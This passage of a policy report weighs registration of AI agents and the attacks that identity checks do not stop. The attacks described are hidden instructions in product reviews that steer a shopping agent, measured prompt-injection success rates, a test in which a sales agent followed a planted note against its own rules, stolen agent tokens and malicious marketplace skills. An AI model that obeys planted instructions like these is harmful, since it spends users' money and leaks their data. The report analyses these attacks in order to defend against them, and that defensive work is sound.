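The main argument for requiring agents to identify themselves is that voluntary systems miss the agents people most want to trace. WorkOS, for instance, learned whose agent had copied its records only because the researcher responsible came forward. Someone harmed by an agent whose operator kept quiet would have nobody to sue. A common identifier would also let investigators link complaints from different shops about the same agent.

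Criminals would not register, or would use stolen identities, as the buyers of fraudulent code-signing certificates did. But the researcher in the WorkOS case would probably have obeyed a law requiring registration. Mandatory registration would therefore help more with accidents and carelessness by law-abiding operators than with crime. If millions of such operators run agents, the accidents could be a large share of the harm. For registration to help, though, the agent's requests would have to include the registered identity. Otherwise, WorkOS would have had nothing to look up in the registry.

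Registration would add little to Ana's shoe purchase, because the shop already has her card details and delivery address, and her bank can find the merchant. It would help most when agents do things that involve no payment, such as copying data, probing websites for weaknesses or phoning strangers.

This group also includes some of the most valuable anonymous uses. EFF's brief describes how ProPublica journalists used a program that posed as an ordinary Amazon customer and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. In another study, researchers used automated browsers to contact Airbnb hosts and found that guests with distinctively African American names were 16 percent less likely to be accepted. If those programs had announced who ran them, the companies could have blocked them or treated them differently, which would have made the results worthless. A legal exemption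 for research would help only if researchers could hide their status from the site they were testing.

Agent registries could make state surveillance easier, which is a more serious worry in some countries than in others. People may soon send agents to look up illnesses, lawyers, trade unions and banned books. If each request carried an identifier that the government could link to a name, website logs would become a record of what citizens had looked up. Even if one government promised not to look at that record, a later one could. Android's developer rule raises a similar problem for dissidents who write apps, but an agent registry could affect everyone who uses an agent.

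Registration would also be harder on individuals who run their own agents than on companies. A company can spread the cost over thousands of customers and hire someone to keep the entries up to date. A student with an open model on her laptop may change its prompt every evening and start twenty sub-agents to compare flights. Lawmakers would have to decide whether she has one agent or twenty-one, and whether a browser that fills in forms counts as an agent. Enforcement would also be difficult, because her agent's traffic comes from her own address and may look much like her own browsing. To catch unregistered agents, the authorities or the websites would need to inspect everyone's traffic more closely, including that of people who use no agent.

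A narrower duty would keep much of the benefit. Lawmakers could require registration from companies that run agents for the public, since these are few enough to inspect and their agents reach the most people. They could require it from private operators when an agent signs contracts, spends other people's money or contacts strangers, but not when it only reads public pages. Chan and colleagues chose similar cases for early experiments with IDs. The registry could also work like vehicle number plates, so that a shop sees a number and only a court can order the registry to reveal the name. A different number for each site would stop shops from combining their records.

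Even this version requires trusting whoever holds the names, and it would have identified the WorkOS agent only if the duty also covered research agents with internet access. A duty limited to commercial operators and consequential acts still seems easier to justify than one for all agents, because it falls on those best able to meet it and doesn't require anyone to register before reading a web page.

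## Attacks that identity systems do not stop or make possible

Even if a law made every operator register its agents, attackers could still trick a registered agent into misusing its permissions, or steal its keys. The system that shops use to recognise honest agents would also be a new target. Attackers could corrupt it to shut those agents out, or watch it to track the people who send them.

### Steering a correctly identified agent

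Ana has signed mandates for one pair of shoes, in either of two models, from one of three shops, for at most 120 dollars. While she is away, the agent reads a product page on which an attacker has hidden an instruction inside a customer review. The result depends on what the instruction asks for:

| Hidden instruction | Signed request and registration | Ana's mandates | Ana's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
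| Buy boots for 300 dollars | Pass | Fail on product and price | None |
| Buy forty pairs | Pass | Fail on quantity | None |
| Buy the worse of the two models for 119 dollars | Pass | Pass | A poor pair of shoes |
| Send a 110-dollar pair to a different address | Pass | Pass | 110 dollars |

The second column is the same in every row because its checks only establish whose agent sent the order. The mandates limit the loss because Ana signed them before the agent read anything hostile, and because the shop and the wallet enforce them outside the agent. If her mandates had also fixed the delivery address, the shop could have refused the last order too. But Ana would have to think of each condition in advance, and many tasks have no price to cap. If the agent answers her email, it is hard to write a rule that allows a reply to her landlord but not a reply that includes her bank details.

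How often such attacks work depends a lot on the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They planted instructions in material that agents would read while calling tools, writing code or operating a computer. About 3% of the attempts worked, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

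Newer models have done better in browsers. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, rewrote published attack techniques by hand and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 140 multi-step attacks succeeded, though with that sample size the true rate could be as high as 2.6%. Saban attributes the success rates of 42% to 98% in earlier papers largely to attack text that researchers had optimised by machine learning, so an attacker who did the same might succeed. The Decoder reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in its own software, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

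Agents that operate a computer through its screen have been easier to hijack. VentureBeat cites results for one such system that Anthropic published in February 2026. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. If each attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in practically every case by then, so some situations seem to resist every variation of an attack. An attack with a low success rate can still hijack many agents if enough of them encounter it. If hidden text on a popular page works on one agent in 200 and 100,000 agents read it, the attacker hijacks 500 of them.

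### The confused deputy

A hijacked agent is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, which turns source code into working software, had permission to write to a folder that also held billing records. A user with no access to those records gave the name of the billing file as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system had correctly checked the compiler's permission but not the user's.

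Reco, which sells security software, produced a modern version with a sales agent running on Anthropic's Fable model. Its testers planted a fake routing note in a customer record, with directions to look up a different company's deals. The agent's instructions prohibited following directions in records, but it ran the search anyway. The search tool allowed this because the agent had permission to use it.

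The usual remedy is to attach authority to the task instead of the agent. If the token had covered only the one customer's record, the search would have failed. This works if somebody can predict which records a task needs. Booth and colleagues say it is an open question how to restrict an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They also ask what can limit the damage after an injection succeeds. Their proposed project starts with agents inside companies and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the ones a shop has to deal with.

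A stricter approach is information flow control, which Microsoft uses in its FIDES system, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In general, software outside the model labels each piece of data with its origin, and fixed rules block sensitive actions that untrusted data has influenced. Since the rules don't depend on the model's judgement, an attacker gains nothing from cleverer wording. But everything Ana's agent knows about the shoes comes from untrusted pages, so a strict rule would block every purchase until she approved it, and she sent the agent so that she wouldn't have to do that.

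### Stolen and shared keys

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can use them without tricking the agent. In August 2025 attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI sales chatbot, to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. Хакер (2025), a Russian security magazine, attributes the compromise to a group called ShinyHunters. The tokens were genuine, so Salesforce accepted them. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the access by revoking every Drift token, which also disconnected customers whose data the attackers had not accessed.

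The Cloud Security Alliance's surveys and GitGuardian's count of leaked secrets showed that easily stolen credentials are common. Sharing credentials also makes a theft harder to contain, because if 50 agents use one key, the owner has to stop all 50 to stop the thief.

The best protection is a key that never leaves a secure chip, though malware on the same computer can still use the chip to sign. Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIQ*, also limit how much an attacker can do after taking over an agent. They assume that he can run copies of it, all with the same keys. In their design, the agent's owner sets how many messages it may send in a session, and a chain of hashes enforces the number. With a limit of five, it works roughly like this:

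1. The agent's software picks a random value, s₀. It hashes s₀ to get s₁, hashes s₁ to get s₂, and continues up to s₅. The owner signs s₅.
2. The agent sends s₄ with its first message. The recipient hashes s₄ and checks that the result is s₅.
3. The agent sends s₃ with its second message, and so on. With the fifth message it sends s₀ and has no values left.

Nobody can compute s₄ from s₅, so an outsider can't supply the next value. A thief who has copied the agent can supply it, but he needs a new chain signed by the owner to send a sixth message. A separate signed token limits the number of sessions. These limits cap the number of harmful messages but not the harm each one does, and one message is enough to leak a password.

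### Malicious skills

An attacker can also publish something malicious openly and rely on people's trust in the site that hosts it. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a public marketplace for skills called ClawHub. In early 2026 the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, nearly all from one campaign that it named ClawHavoc. The attackers disguised the skills as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and included instructions to install a supporting program first. On Macs, that program stole passwords. Zou and colleagues cite a later count of more than 824 malicious skills.

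Signing alone would not have stopped this. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, so the attackers could have signed the skills with their own keys, and every signature would have been valid. Signatures would have helped with the clean-up, because the marketplace could have removed everything signed with a known bad key, but the attackers could then have made new keys.

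InterSAGE adds a check on what a skill may do. The skill's distributor signs a credential naming the agent that uses the skill, and other agents verify that the skill needs only permissions listed on the agent's identity card. This would catch a shoe-size skill that required permission to send email. It would not have caught ClawHavoc's fake supporting programs, because users ran them themselves, outside the agent and its permissions.

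A marketplace therefore has to inspect the skills too, including the instructions they give to people. Automated scans may not be enough. Zou and colleagues cite a Cisco finding that 26% of the skills it analysed had security vulnerabilities. Most of these vulnerabilities are probably accidental, so a scanner that flagged them all would do little to identify malicious skills.

### What a "verified" mark does to other checks

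A marketplace that inspects skills or agents would probably want to display the result as a badge, and people might then stop checking for themselves. There is little direct evidence of this for agents, but older research on websites gives some cause for concern.

In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007), 27 people classified 12 websites as legitimate or fraudulent. Extended validation, which displayed a vetted company name on genuine sites, did not help them spot the fakes. People who had read a help file about the browser's security features were more likely to accept both real and fake sites when no warning appeared. The study was small, but it suggests people can take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety.

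A mark can also attract untrustworthy applicants. Edelman (2006), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that websites certified by TRUSTe, a company that issued privacy seals, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. A dubious shop gains much more from a seal than an honest shop with a good name, and will apply if the issuer doesn't check applicants closely.

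An agent may be easier to mislead than a person because its model reads the whole Agent Card as text, and a fraudster can write "verified" in the card's description. The operator can use ordinary software to check the real verification mark and delete such claims before the model sees them. The model might still treat a verified domain as evidence of good service. Operators could test for this by showing a model the same offers with and without the mark.

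### Shutting out honest agents

If shops turn away agents that a registry doesn't list, a company can hurt a rival by getting the rival's agent removed. For example, if a registry suspended any agent after 20 complaints, a competitor of AgentCo could file 20 from new accounts in the week before Christmas. AgentCo would miss its busiest days even if the registry later restored its listing.

The registry could partly guard against false complaints by requiring each one to include a request signed by the agent, which a competitor can't forge. But if the signature covers only the shop's host name, a dishonest shop can attach it to an invented request. The shop could also plant instructions on its own pages, wait for the agent to follow them, and report the result as an attack. So the registry should hear from the operator before it removes an agent, although a harmful agent would keep working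 in the meantime. In serious cases, the registry could tell shops about the complaint at once and let each decide how to respond.

Agents can also lose their standing through someone else's fault. When Google stopped trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, website owners who had done nothing wrong had to find another authority. According to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues* (2025), Chrome continued to accept certificates that the two had issued by the end of July 2025, and companies could override the decision on their own computers. An agent registry could likewise reject a careless issuer's new credentials and keep accepting its old ones. This is riskier if the issuer's key was stolen, because the thief can backdate new credentials, and only a log can show which ones are old.

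The damage from one failure grows with the number of agents or sites that depend on the same company. Cloudflare gives this as a reason for becoming a certificate authority, since a small group of authorities issues much of the web's supply of certificates, according to Help Net Security's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026). It also plans to replace revoked certificates automatically across millions of sites. Its certificate authority would give website owners another option, but an operator that used it could depend on Cloudflare for its certificate, its place on the list of approved bots and its access to many shops.

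Registries can also break down. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If a purchase needs five such services, such as a registry, a log, a DNS provider, a wallet and a payment processor, and they fail independently, at least one of them will be down for a total of about 44 hours a year. During an outage, a shop can admit agents it can't check, which gives attackers a reason to cause outages, or it can turn them away and lose sales. For a small purchase, such as a pair of shoes, the shop can probably rely on a check result saved the day before.

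### Learning who deals with whom

To check an agent, a shop may have to query a registry, and the registry's operator then learns of the visit. If Ana's agent has its own identifier, the registry might receive queries about it in one week from a fertility clinic, a pharmacy and a shop that sells cots. The queries don't include anything the agent wrote, but anyone with access to the registry's records could guess a lot about Ana. Avizheh and colleagues accept a similar risk in their design, assuming that the central provider follows the rules but may infer who deals with whom. They try to minimise what the provider sees, but don't analyse how much information still leaks.

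One solution is for the agent to show each shop a signed, dated statement that its credential is still valid, which it would collect from the registry every hour. These requests would reveal to the registry that the agent was active, but not which shops it visited. However, a revocation could take an hour to reach every shop.

Shops could also download the full list of revoked credentials, as browsers do, so that nobody sees which credential they look up. Revocations can take effect quickly this way. In *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, Mozilla reports that its revocation systems protected Firefox users within three hours of the eMudhra incident's disclosure. But a list for hundreds of millions of short-lived agents could be much longer than a browser's and would change constantly.

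Neither method stops shops from comparing their own records. Giving the agent a different identifier at each shop would make that harder, but a shop then couldn't tell whether another shop had banned the agent. Public logs reveal information about companies as well as people. For example, a rival could see from the Agent Name Service's log how often AgentCo releases a new version of its agent.

### If a signature algorithm fails

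Digital signatures are safe only as long as nobody can work out a private key from the public one. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography now used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both are moving their own systems to new cryptography by mid-2027.

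CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that several cryptographers suspect P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard. Just over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of this type on 15 March 2027, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*. None of this shows that anyone can break P-256 today. Mozilla doesn't know what the labs found, but it assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used public-key system and would use that ability against high-value targets.

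The most valuable target among agent systems would be a registry's root key, such as InterSAGE's. Cloudflare (2026) similarly argued that as long as breaking each key with the first quantum computers is slow and expensive, attackers will concentrate on long-lived keys that give lasting access, such as those behind root certificates.

Replacing a registry's algorithm would involve at least five steps:

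1. The registry's operator lists everything that uses the old algorithm, including cards, certificates, access tokens and log signatures. The US National Security Agency asks owners of national security systems to make a similar inventory, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.
2. It creates a new root key, and every verifier installs the public half.
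3. Each agent operator creates new keys and proves that they belong to it. A signature made with the old key is good evidence only while the old algorithm still holds, so it is safer to do this early.
4. The registry issues new credentials and publishes the new keys beside the old ones.
5. Verifiers stop accepting the old signatures.

The new keys add little protection until the last step, because an attacker can keep using the old algorithm wherever someone still accepts it. For instance, an A2A card names its own signing algorithm, so each client needs its own list of acceptable algorithms. But a registry that takes the last step too soon will cut off every shop with outdated software.

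Some systems would have particular trouble:

| System | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A2A Agent Cards | Cards have no expiry date, so old ones may stay in catalogues for years |
| Web Bot Auth | Every request needs a new, much larger signature |
| Drake's registry | The agent's permanent key is built into a chip, so the owner may need new hardware |
| ERC-8004 | Owners would have to move their entries to a new kind of account, and those who have lost their keys can't |
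| AP2 | A bank may need to rely on an old mandate after its signature has become forgeable |

Post-quantum signatures are much larger than current ones. A P-256 signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, takes 2,420. Written as text in a request header, the ML-DSA signature takes 3,228 characters, compared with 88 for P-256. For websites, browser makers plan to use Merkle Tree Certificates, which replace the signatures on certificates with short proofs that a certificate is in a trusted registry. The same method could shorten an agent's certificate, but not the signature the agent makes for each request.

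Hash functions rest on different mathematics from public-key signatures, so old log entries should remain useful. If someone had put the hash of Ana's mandate in a public log in 2026, the bank could still show years later that the mandate existed that year. Avizheh and colleagues use hash-based signatures for the same reason. One such method, XMSS, signs with one-time keys, so the signer has to track which ones it has used. That would be awkward for AgentCo, which would have to prevent thousands of copies of its agent from using the same key.

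The replacements may have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affects no system in use. In November Anthropic published theoretical work on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. That work poses no practical threat, but Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. One expert quoted there recommends hybrid schemes. A registry could put both an old and a new signature on each card, so a forger would have to break both algorithms. This works only if verifiers require both signatures, and it makes the cards even longer.

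Goldberg and Voci write in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* that the move to post-quantum authentication has only just begun. US federal agencies have until the end of 2031 to complete it for their most sensitive systems. Cloudflare has brought its target forward from 2029 to the end of 2027, as IT-Administrator's *Cloudflare und Chrome drücken beim Quantenschutz aufs Gas* reports. Most agent registries are still drafts or have few users, so changing their formats now would be fairly easy. But Mozilla notes that no publicly trusted authority offers post-quantum certificates yet. The Agent Name Service relies on such authorities for its server certificates, so it can't finish the move until they do.
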